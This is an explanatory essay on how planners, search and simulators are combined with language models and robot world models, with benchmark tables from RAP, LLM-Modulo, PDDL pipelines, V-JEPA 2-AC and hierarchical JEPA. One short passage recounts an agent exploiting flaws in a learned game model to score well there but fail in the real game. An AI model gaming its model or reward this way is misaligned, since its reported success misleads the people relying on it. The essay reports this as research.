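A reasoning model predicts and searches in the same stream of text, so it is hard to tell how much each ability contributes. Other systems leave the language model unchanged and add a planner or a simulator as separate software. If planning is a small addition to a good predictor, a short search program should be enough to turn a language model into a good planner. If poor prediction holds a language model back, it should do much better with a perfect simulator. Researchers have tried both, as well as a compromise in which the language model writes down the rules and a classical planner finds the plan.

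### Searching over outcomes the model imagines

RAP, short for Reasoning via Planning, resembles the main loop that Tallinn described to Karnofsky. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used LLaMA-33B, an early open-weight model, both to predict what actions do and to suggest which ones to try. Monte Carlo tree search, the method MuZero uses, decided which imagined futures to explore. In Blocksworld, RAP treats each new state in the tree as follows:

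1. Ordinary code lists the legal actions.
2. The language model, after reading a few solved examples, assigns a probability to each action.
3. The language model predicts what each action would change, and code updates the list of facts.
4. Code counts how many goal facts hold in the resulting state.
5. RAP combines the probability and the count into a reward for each action.

RAP then follows the action with the highest reward and repeats these steps until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. It uses the rewards along the path to guide the next pass, as MuZero's search uses predicted values.

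In the four-block task, the fourth step would reward stacking B on C too early, but RAP can make that mistake on one pass and avoid it on the next. Hao and colleagues show this in a similar task. When the model wrote a single plan, it put the orange block on the red one too early and failed. With RAP, it made the same mistake in its first passes and then found a different route.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, grouped by the length of the shortest plan.

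| Method | 2 actions (30 tasks) | 4 actions (57 tasks) | 6 actions (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one plan | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten plans | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4, one plan | 50 | 63 | 40 |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 passes | 100 | 86 | 26 |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 passes | 100 | 88 | 42 |

A fairly short program therefore lifted a weak model above GPT-4, but the program also supplied some of the knowledge needed to solve the problems. Its code used the exact rules to list the legal moves, and it counted goal facts as a simple value function. The language model only had to predict the effects of moves, which were certain to be legal as long as it had not lost track of the blocks. The result is thus weaker evidence than it seems that a planner takes little work to build.

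The tasks are also small. Five blocks have only 866 possible states, and a program with the exact rules could visit all of them in a fraction of a second. RAP with 20 passes still failed on more than half of the six-action tasks. With the larger Llama-2 70B and ten passes, it solved 74 per cent of six-action tasks but only 9 per cent of twelve-action tasks. A longer plan requires more predictions, any of which can be wrong, and ten passes cover a smaller share of the possible plans. About a year later, o1-preview solved nearly all tasks of this size without an external search.

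In school mathematics, much of RAP's advantage came from making several attempts. LLaMA-33B answered 29.4 per cent of the questions correctly with one chain of reasoning and 48.6 per cent with ten passes of RAP, but a majority vote over ten separate chains reached 46.8 per cent.

*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) uses the same idea with a breadth-first search. One of its tests is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The model proposes next calculations and rates each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". From 4, 9, 10 and 13, it might calculate 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

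*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved only 4 per cent of these games with an ordinary chain of reasoning. The tree search did significantly better, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It visited about 70 partial solutions and called the model four times for each, about 280 calls in all. Yet a program that tried every pair of numbers with every operation would check fewer than 4,000 combinations, which takes a computer almost no time. Search takes a lot of computation when a language model is the simulator, so it has to examine few options and judge them well.

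### How accurate the judge has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how well the model has to judge candidate solutions. They split a system into a generator that writes the solutions, an evaluator that scores them, and a planning method that connects the two. The tasks were turning questions into database queries and solving school mathematics problems by writing short programs. The generator was always CodeLlama-13B, a small model for writing code.

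Ziru Chen and colleagues compared tree search with two simpler methods. Re-ranking generates a few complete solutions and picks the one with the highest score. Iterative correction picks the best solution, has the generator revise it, and repeats. To create evaluators of different quality, they took correct verdicts and reversed some at random. With an evaluator that was right 80 per cent of the time or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90 per cent it improved sharply and began to overtake them.

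A search needs such a good evaluator because most of the steps it examines are wrong. Suppose one of ten possible next steps is right. An evaluator with 80 per cent accuracy approves the right step 80 per cent of the time, but it also approves an average of 1.8 of the nine wrong ones, so only 31 per cent of the steps it approves are right. That share rises to 50 per cent if the evaluator is 90 per cent accurate, and to 92 per cent if it is 99 per cent accurate. The search then builds on the approved steps, and the evaluator approves more wrong steps at the next level.

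Real evaluators fell short of this standard. When Ziru Chen and colleagues showed them one correct and one incorrect solution, CodeLlama-13B scored the correct one higher in 49 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 76 per cent of cases on database queries and 94 per cent on mathematics. Running the candidate programs and showing the evaluator the results raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on queries from about 65 to 90 per cent. Even with this improved evaluator, tree search gave correct queries in 66.0 per cent of cases on the easier of two query sets, compared with 67.0 per cent for re-ranking.

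Tree search also took much longer than re-ranking. With CodeLlama as evaluator, it took 296 seconds per question on the harder set, compared with 17 for re-ranking. Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search scored only modestly higher than re-ranking on the easier set, at 76.2 per cent compared with 71.0. On the harder set, tree search with a perfect evaluator scored only 29.3 per cent, mainly because the generator rarely wrote a correct query.

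These models are now old, and current ones are much better judges. A newer test suggests that searching no longer hurts the best models' results but doesn't improve them much either. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on planning workflows for disaster response, such as reconstructing a satellite image and then assessing the damage to buildings. The model must choose from 26 software tools, many of them similar, and name the right ones in the right order with the right inputs. An answer counts only if it matches the reference workflow exactly. The table shows the percentage of 233 tasks that each of five models solved. ReAct is a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and choosing the next tool.

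| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | ReAct | Tree of Thoughts | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.2 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.1 | 62.2 | 64.4 | 62.2 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.9 | 36.1 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.6 | 58.8 | 38.6 | 41.6 | 28.8 |
| Ministral-3B | 10.3 | 21.0 | 36.9 | 18.9 | 3.9 |

GPT-5.4 did best with RAP, but it solved only three more tasks than with ReAct, and Zhitong Chen and colleagues ran each combination only once. The choice of method mattered far more for Ministral-3B, which solved 86 tasks with ReAct. With RAP it solved 9, fewer than when it answered directly.

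Zhitong Chen and colleagues suspect that weak models cannot judge half-finished workflows, so the search amplifies their errors. One sign is that 11 per cent of RAP's failures were workflows that stopped too early, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the other methods. But Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, did better with RAP than with any other method, and DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the stronger models, did much worse with it. Few of the tasks require much search, since the average workflow has two or three steps and the main difficulty is telling similar tools apart.

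### Leaving the search or the checking to exact software

If a language model is an unreliable judge of plans, a designer can have a more reliable program check them instead. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, proposes this approach. The language model generates a plan, and a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts an invalid plan, checks it. If the plan fails, the model tries again. Valmeekam and colleagues report that this approach solved 82 per cent of a subset of the PlanBench Blocksworld tasks and 70 per cent of the Logistics tasks.

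A reliable check is useful even if the model learns nothing from its failures. A model that solves a third of tasks at each attempt would solve 80 per cent within four attempts if the attempts were independent and the check recognised the successes. Attempts at the same task are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a task tends to misunderstand it again. A system with a reliable check may run out of attempts, but it will never return a broken plan, whereas o1-preview often did.

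A verifier needs the exact rules, however, and anyone who has written them in PDDL can run Fast Downward instead, which solved all 600 Blocksworld tasks. The design makes more sense when a problem can't be expressed for a classical planner or searched efficiently by one, but people can still write checks for its solutions. For example, a program can easily check whether an itinerary stays within a budget, even if the traveller's other wishes would be hard to write in PDDL.

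Another approach is to have the language model write the PDDL file. In La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, the pipeline works like this:

1. A language model turns the description of the task into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, and then into PDDL.
2. A classical planner such as Fast Downward looks for a plan.
3. A validator reports any errors in the files.
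4. The language model reads the reports and chooses a repair, for example to fix the syntax or restore a constraint it left out.
5. After at most four rounds, the language model translates the plan back into English.

Here the language model supplies the world model but does not search. The pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate across four PlanBench domains from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent. The table shows the results for two other models, in per cent. The last three tasks come from a different test, Google's Natural Plan, and mostly involve satisfying constraints.

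| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with pipeline | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
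| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing from the pipeline on the PlanBench tasks because it already solved about 97 per cent of them. GPT-5.4 gained a lot, but its scores without the pipeline average a suspiciously low 28 per cent, far below those of the smaller GPT-5-mini. This may mean that GPT-5.4 did little reasoning before it answered. If so, the planner replaced reasoning that the model could have done itself, using more compute.

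Small differences in these results mean little, because GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan agreed with the reference answer. When La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same plans three times, the success rate on one task varied by as much as 12 points. That variation is too small to explain the gains of 50 points or more.

Attaching the planner took little work because Fast Downward already existed. Most of the remaining failures came from the models describing the task incorrectly. In trip planning, the reference answers count a travel day towards the stay in both cities, but GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only towards the stay in the city the traveller leaves. A planner can't correct this error because it solves the problem as written in the problem file.

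The pipeline can even make a good model worse. On Sokoban levels with very long corridors, it raised GPT-5-mini's score from about 13 to 34 per cent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78 to 20. Corridors leave a planner few choices, so the translation into PDDL probably caused the drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash could evidently solve most of these levels but couldn't write down their rules correctly. Huang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they asked a model to write its own search program.

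Adding a planner or a simulator to a language model gives the best support for the claim that planning takes little computation once a good world model exists. But the world model has to be in a form that a planner can use, and most of a language model's information about the world is not.

### Giving the agent an exact copy of its environment

A simulator can supply the predictions directly, without written rules. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of their environment to use as a simulator. An agent could try an action in the copy and see the result before deciding what to do in the real environment. Because the predictions were always right, the experiment tested only whether the agent could use them.

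The test ran nine models that can read images through four kinds of task: crossing a grid without falling through the ice (FrozenLake), pushing boxes onto targets (Sokoban), walking to a place in a realistic 3D scene, and moving objects with a robot arm. Each agent worked in three modes. In the first it wasn't told about the simulator, in the second it could choose when to use the simulator, and in the third it had to simulate actions before taking them.

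The table compares the first two modes. All figures are percentages, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42 | 38 | 66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 27 | 99.6 |
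| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 7 |

With the simulator available, average success fell for six models, rose slightly for two and stayed level for one. Judging by the usage figures, each model attempted 684 tasks, so GPT-5's gain of one percentage point is about seven tasks. GPT-5 gained more in the two grid games, where looking ahead matters most. Its success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent in FrozenLake and from 6 to 14 per cent in Sokoban, though the Sokoban gain is only about five games.

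Requiring agents to use the simulator did more harm than making it optional, and lowered the average score in every task. Agents that called the simulator more often also succeeded less often. On its own, that correlation is weak evidence that the simulator caused the failures, because an agent stuck on a hard task has more reason to call it.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help sort the failures and found three points where an agent goes wrong. They illustrated the method with an agent that has to escape from a locked room by breaking down a metal door or crawling through an air vent.

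The agent first has to choose what to simulate. If the options are a door and a vent, a good planner would try both. The agents often skipped the simulation or tested only the option they already preferred, so they didn't discover a better one.

Next, the agent has to read the result correctly. If the door is still standing in the simulation, the agent should conclude that force won't work. Agents sometimes misread such results or trusted their original belief more than the simulation.

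Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop simulating and act. Many agents kept revising their plans after each simulation and repeated the same actions without making progress.

A search algorithm settles all three points in advance. The seven-line planner tries every sequence, scores each result by a fixed rule, and acts once it has tried them all. The agents had to make these decisions themselves, and a perfect predictor didn't help them do it.

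### Three objections to the simulator test

The newest of the nine models was GPT-5, and Qian and colleagues left out Gemini and Claude because of the expense, so the results may not hold for current models. Only the two GPT-5 models improved with the simulator, which suggests that stronger models may use one better. GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 also suggests this, since it decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. However, it experimented in the real game and had no simulator.

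The interface may also have been awkward. In the algorithm Qian and colleagues describe, each simulation uses one of a limited number of turns, leaving fewer for acting. Every simulation also starts from the real current state, so the agent can see only one move ahead unless an action bundles several moves. In Sokoban, a bad push may not cause visible trouble until much later. Simulated results and real observations also go into the same long history, where the agent can confuse them.

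*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested a simpler arrangement, in which a program controls the simulator. The test used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. At each of 1,590 decision points, the program offered four possible actions and attached a note to each. The language model rated each action from 1 to 9, and the program chose the highest-rated one. Fast Downward worked out which action was best. The table shows the percentage of decision points at which the program chose the best action.

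| Note attached to each action | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The true next observation | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

True observations improved every model's choices by 8 to 11 points, even though these models are fairly small. The program made two of the three decisions by simulating every option and acting on the highest score, so the model only had to interpret the results. This suggests that much of the trouble in the other test came from letting the agent control the simulator, although the two tests used different models and tasks.

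The models' own predictions didn't help. Whether an action could be carried out mattered most, and Llama predicted success for 86 per cent of the impossible actions. The two larger models made this mistake less often, but mainly for actions they had already rated lowest without a prediction. A model that both predicts an outcome and judges it uses the same knowledge for both. RAP avoided part of this problem in Blocksworld because ordinary code determined which actions were possible.

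The predictions did help over whole games. Qwen completed 81.3 per cent of 134 games without notes, 90.3 per cent with its own predictions and 88.8 per cent with true observations. But when Qwen acted on a prediction about where to find an object it needed, the object was there only a third of the time. Chen and Chen conclude that the notes worked mainly as reminders. Notes that only repeated what Qwen had seen earlier raised the completion rate to 87.3 per cent, because they stopped it from searching the same shelves again.

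Gemma also did better with the notes than the same program did without them. But with true observations it completed 77.6 per cent of the games, exactly as many as when it skipped the whole procedure and took its first choice. A higher success rate with a simulated outcome in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model is using that outcome to plan.

### Training agents to use a simulator

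The remaining objection is that nobody had taught these agents to use a simulator. Qian and colleagues, who raise this point themselves, doubt that prompting can teach an agent when to simulate and recommend reinforcement learning with the simulator as a tool. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats deciding when to simulate and how to use the results as the central open problems.

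Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, trained agents in this way. Their simulator is a language model that they fine-tuned to predict what happens next, using expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts. Before each action, a small extra layer in the agent's network chooses how many steps to imagine, which can be none. The agent and the simulator then take turns to produce that many steps, and the agent reads the result and acts. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is:

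```
reward = task reward − a × (steps imagined) − b
```

The constant a is a small penalty for imagining, and b is a small penalty for taking another step. The agent therefore learns to look ahead only when this improves its chances enough to outweigh the penalty for imagining.

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the results on 140 ALFWorld tasks were:

| Training | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of experts, no simulator | 70.7 |
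| Simulator, without the reinforcement learning stage | 71.4 |
| Simulator, with the reinforcement learning stage | 88.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, access to the simulator helped the agent complete only one more task. After reinforcement learning, the agent completed 24 more. This supports the view that agents have to learn how to use a simulator. But reinforcement learning also gives the agent practice at the tasks themselves, and that practice alone might account for some of the 24.

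Youwei Liu and colleagues also tested a version that prompted the agent without training it. This version completed 41.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19.3 per cent for the same model using ReAct, so untrained agents can sometimes benefit from a simulator. However, the simulator had been trained on expert demonstrations of the same chores, and its predictions may have given the agent some of the experts' knowledge. The prompted agent did worse when the simulator was DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without that training.

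With a fixed horizon, success was highest at three imagined steps and then declined, as the predicted facts became less accurate with every step. The trained agent did better than any fixed horizon and used less computation.

Another method builds the predictor into the agent. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) first rewards an agent for predicting the next state in terms close in meaning to what happens, and then rewards it for completing tasks. This agent beat one trained on task rewards alone by 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ² Bench, a test of tool-using agents. Because both agents had reinforcement learning on the tasks, the difference is better evidence that learning to predict helps an agent act, but it doesn't show that the agent considers alternatives before it chooses.

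Developers can also use a simulator only during training, to give the agent practice. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulators that work in text, describes DeepAgent, which learns to use software tools by calling imitations of them that a language model produces. The trained agent then doesn't have to simulate anything before it acts.

However, as the agent explores, it reaches situations that the simulator's training didn't cover, and the simulated responses become less like what a real tool would return. One remedy is to store the state of the simulated world in an ordinary database, so that each tool call becomes a query with a definite answer. The developers then have exact rules again, at least for the part of the world that fits in the database.

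## Robots that plan with learned models

Nobody can write down the exact state of a kitchen the way a database stores the state of an online shop, so a robot has to predict from camera images. Its actions are amounts of movement instead of items on a list, so its planner cannot try them all even one step ahead. Both the model and the search are therefore approximate, and either can cause a failure.

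### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of building AI around a world model and a planner. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to do so. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes that machines learn their world model mostly by observation, because trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous. The system then chooses actions in a loop:

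1. A perception module turns the latest observation into a state, which is a list of numbers.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module scores each predicted state, with lower numbers for better states, and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.
6. The system carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and starts again.

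Designers fix one part of the cost by hand. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future costs, so it serves as a value function. The model is a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which predicts the numbers in the state rather than the pixels of the next image, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

LeCun wrote in 2022 that designing and training the world model was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone with a model that predicts the results of actions "can use that for planning". In his slides for the same lecture, *World Models* (2026), he advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a model, and to use it only to adjust the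 model or the critic when a plan does not turn out as predicted.

LeCun considers planning computationally demanding, although these statements make it sound like a small addition. In his 2022 paper, he calls it "onerous" because the system has to run its model many times for each decision. Uncertain outcomes also multiply the possible futures at every step, so the planner must discard most of them unexamined. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says the pioneers of AI failed to realise that search is "intractable most of the time".

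LeCun also leaves open how to plan at several time scales. A commuter decides to drive to the station and catch a train, then works out how to leave the house, and eventually how to move each muscle. In LeCun's sketch, an upper level chooses intermediate states and a lower level looks for actions to reach them. He wanted machines to learn these levels from data, but in 2022 he called hierarchical planning "a difficult topic with few solutions".

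### Model predictive control and the cross-entropy method

Control engineers call LeCun's loop model predictive control. The robot plans a few steps ahead, takes only the first step, and plans again from what it then observes. The method needs a way to find a good sequence when actions are continuous, and many robot planners use the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw candidate sequences at random from a bell curve, with an average and a spread for every number in the sequence.
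2. Run each candidate through the world model and score the result.
3. Keep the best few candidates.
4. Replace the averages and spreads with those of the candidates kept.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then return the final averages as the plan.

Suppose a gripper has to move 9 cm to the right, and the plan is a single number, the distance to move. Each plan's score is the distance the model predicts between the target and where the gripper stops. The search starts with an average of 0 and a spread of 10, and draws six candidates per round.

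| Round | Candidate moves (cm) | Best three | New average | New spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12, −4, 3, 7, 11, 16 | 3, 7, 11 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13 | 7, 8, 10 | 8.3 | 1.2 |

After two rounds, the planner would move the gripper 8.3 cm. If friction stops it at 7.5 cm, the next plan starts from there and covers the remaining 1.5 cm.

This planner's code is nearly as short as the seven-line loop, and the planner needs no training. It calls the model once per candidate for each step of the plan, so its running time depends on how many candidates it needs and how fast the model is.

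### V-JEPA 2-AC

Meta ran the first prominent test of LeCun's approach on real robot arms. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. They then froze it and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict how the state changes when a robot arm moves. This stage used under 62 hours of video of people operating an arm by remote control, along with the gripper's position in each frame. The videos included failed attempts and had no task or reward labels.

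A person sets the robot's goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The planner minimises the distance between the predicted state and the state computed from the photograph. Assran and colleagues ran the system in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour, and with Cosmos, a video generator that they combined with the same planning method. The table gives success rates in per cent, from 20 attempts per task for each system except Cosmos, which had 10.

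| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Move a held cup | 75 | 15 | – |
| Move a held box | 75 | 70 | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 | 0 |

Predicting abstract states instead of images made planning far faster. V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts abstract states, planned only one action ahead. For each action, it examined 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds on one graphics card. Cosmos, which predicts images, took four minutes to examine a tenth as many, so each of its predictions took about 150 times as long. A pick-and-place attempt has 18 actions, so planning it takes almost five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and over an hour with Cosmos.

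Replanning also made up for inaccurate predictions. In one reaching task, the action with the best predicted outcome pointed in the right direction but covered only about half the distance. The arm can still reach its target if it replans after every move.

However, people had done part of the planning for the pick-and-place tasks. Besides the final photograph, they gave the robot two more, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination. The program switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model had to infer the directions of movement from the image.

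### Planning without the intermediate photographs

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC's ordinary planner failed in all 100 pick-and-place attempts when the robot got only the final photograph. The arm has to go to the object before it can carry it, and this can temporarily make the scene look less like the goal. A planner that tries to reduce the difference from the goal at every step avoids such detours. The same thing happens in Blocksworld when a planner that counts goal facts stacks B on C too early.

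The paper adds a second world model that predicts further ahead. A trained encoder compresses a series of arm movements into a macro-action of four numbers. The upper planner uses the cross-entropy method to find macro-actions that lead to the scene in the final photograph. The first predicted state in that plan becomes the goal for the lower planner. Both planners replan at every step.

With the second level, the robot placed the cup in 70 per cent of attempts and the box in 60 per cent. Its success rate at opening and closing drawers rose from 30 to 70 per cent. The second model learned without rewards from about 130 hours of the same kind of unlabelled video as the first. π0.5-DROID, a policy that follows written instructions without planning, placed the cup in 68 per cent of attempts and the box in 36 per cent.

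This is good evidence that a planner can be a modest addition to a robot's world model. In simulated tests, the extra level reduced computation by up to a factor of three because the planner had fewer steps to search. But the upper model trained on segments of at most four seconds, so the result may not extend to tasks that take minutes, such as clearing a dinner table.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, gives each level its own description of the world and its own time scale. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18 per cent of attempts with one level and 73 per cent with three, which also used less computation. Adding a fourth level lowered the rate to 63 per cent.

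The upper levels kept the robot's location but lost the exact positions of its legs, which gave the planner a better measure of progress. At the lowest level, almost every distant place in the maze seemed equally far from the goal, so the planner could not use distance to choose a direction. At the upper levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors. When Zhang and colleagues used these distances to score a one-level planner's rollouts, it reached at most 31 per cent, so most of the improvement also required planning at several levels.

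Models with more levels also need longer recordings. In Push-T, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block, many recordings were too short for a three-level model. It could use only 58 per cent of the training data available to the one-level model, and it performed poorly. Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA on real-robot data only by comparing its plans with the paths of human operators, and nobody had yet used it to control a physical robot.

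### Good models and bad proposals

A planner has to choose many more numbers at each step for a legged robot than for the arms in these experiments. *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2022) tested planning on a simulated ant with 8 joints and a simulated humanoid robot, the OP3, with 20. It compared a learned model with the exact simulator, and random candidates with candidates from a learned proposal policy. The policy had learned from recordings of a successful agent, but it received information only about the robot's body, not about the goal.

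For each decision, the planner compared 2,000 rollouts of 30 steps, repeatedly copying promising ones and dropping the rest. It had access to the true reward for every state but had no value function. The table shows average rewards.

| Method | Ant, walk forward | OP3, walk forward | OP3, walk backward | OP3, reach target poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trained agent | 1,580 | 480 | 570 | 730 |
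| Exact simulator, random candidates | 717 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Learned model, random candidates | 231 | 8 | −7 | 15 |
| Proposal policy without planning | 615 | 277 | 318 | 36 |
| Exact simulator, proposed candidates | 1,064 | 112 | 472 | 178 |
| Learned model, proposed candidates | 1,177 | 247 | 473 | 170 |

Planning by choosing among random action sequences got the ant moving but was useless for the OP3, even with a perfect model, partly because the OP3 has 20 joints. If each joint only had to move in the right half of its range, a random action would get all 20 right about once in a million tries, and a 30-step plan needs 30 such actions.

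With proposed candidates, the planner did about as well using the learned model as using the exact simulator, so the quality of the model was no longer the main limit. The planner still earned less than a quarter of the trained agent's reward for reaching target poses. In the OP3's forward walk, planning with the exact simulator did worse than following the proposals without planning, possibly because a 30-step rollout without a value function doesn't account for a fall that comes later.

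Byravan and colleagues also gave new agents a model fully trained on the same task, and the agents learned hardly any faster. A proposal policy trained on the same task did speed up learning, but one trained on a different task slowed it down. A world model may be reusable across tasks, but part of what makes planning work is specific to each task.

The tree search in *WorldPlanner* relies on proposals even more heavily. Its policy proposes several short action sequences from a state, the visual world model predicts where each leads, and only those results enter the tree. Unlike MuZero's search, where the prior favours likely moves but leaves the others available, WorldPlanner's can never choose a movement that the policy did not propose. This should keep the search close to familiar behaviour, where the predicted images are less likely to show things that could not happen.

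### Why planning needs a more accurate model

In physical tasks, errors can grow as well as accumulate over a rollout. Suppose a robot pushes a cup across a table and the model's prediction is off by 1 mm for a single push. A cup in a slightly wrong position turns slightly wrongly when pushed, so suppose that each further push also enlarges the existing error by 20 per cent:

```
new error = 1.2 × old error + 1 mm
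```

The model's prediction error is 1 mm after one push, 7 mm after five, 26 mm after ten and 187 mm after twenty. If the gripper can tolerate an error of 26 mm, the robot can plan ten pushes ahead. Halving the error on each push would extend that only to thirteen, so a large improvement in one-step prediction can add little to the length of a useful plan.

Assran and colleagues tried to limit the growth in prediction error by also training V-JEPA 2-AC on two-step rollouts, in which the second prediction starts from the first. They report that accuracy still falls with every further step.

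Planners also pick plans that the model overrates, as in the four-block example, and comparing more plans makes this more likely. Suppose a model is right about 999 plans in 1,000 and wrongly rates the remaining one as excellent. It would score 99.9 per cent on a test of randomly chosen plans. But a planner that compares 8,000 independent candidates, as many as V-JEPA 2-AC examines for one action, has a 99.97 per cent chance of including at least one bad plan, which it would then choose over the good ones.

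In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described training an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the model from firing, so it did very well in the model but badly in the real game. They reduced the problem by making the model more random, so that the trick no longer worked reliably.

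In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in a planner. They added an upper level to LeWorldModel, a small JEPA, without retraining the lower level. On Push-T tasks with the goal 50 steps away, the original planner succeeded in 52.7 per cent of attempts and the two-level planner in 38.7 per cent. When they replaced the two-level planner's intermediate goals with real states from a recording, its success rate rose to 73.3 per cent. The lower level could therefore reach good intermediate goals, but the upper level was choosing bad ones.

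They then compared the upper model's predictions with what had really happened in the recordings.

| Source of the macro-actions | Error at the intermediate state | Error at the final state |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| The planner | 0.347 | 0.011 |

With recorded macro-actions, the error grew from the first state to the second, as expected. Inside the model, the planner's macro-actions led almost exactly to the goal, but the intermediate state was four times further from the truth. The planner's objective depended only on the final state, so it had found macro-actions unlike any in the training data that seemed to reach the goal directly. MuZero's model was similarly unreliable for behaviour outside its training games.

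A model can even predict well because it leaves out what the planner needs. Zhang and colleagues trained a one-level model on recordings of real robot arms in many different rooms. The room stays the same throughout a recording, so it is easy to predict, while the arm is hard to predict. The model learned to represent the room but not the arm, and its plans were no better than keeping the arm still. They fixed this by adding a second training objective, which required the model's states to contain enough information to work out which action led from one state to the next.

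### What the remedies require

Planning over short horizons and replanning often keeps errors from accumulating, and this approach made V-JEPA 2-AC work. But the robot has to plan again before every movement, and a person or another system has to supply intermediate goals.

Another remedy is to search only near familiar behaviour. Caselli and colleagues had their upper planner start from macro-actions in the training data and consider small variations. At 50 steps, success rose from 38.7 to 48.7 per cent, and to 64.0 per cent when the robot also kept to its first list of intermediate goals instead of replanning them. At 75 steps, the restricted search raised success from 15.3 to 32.7 per cent, but keeping to the first list reduced it to 22.0 per cent, because the robot could no longer correct a bad list. Such a planner is also unlikely to find a good solution that is very different from the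 training data.

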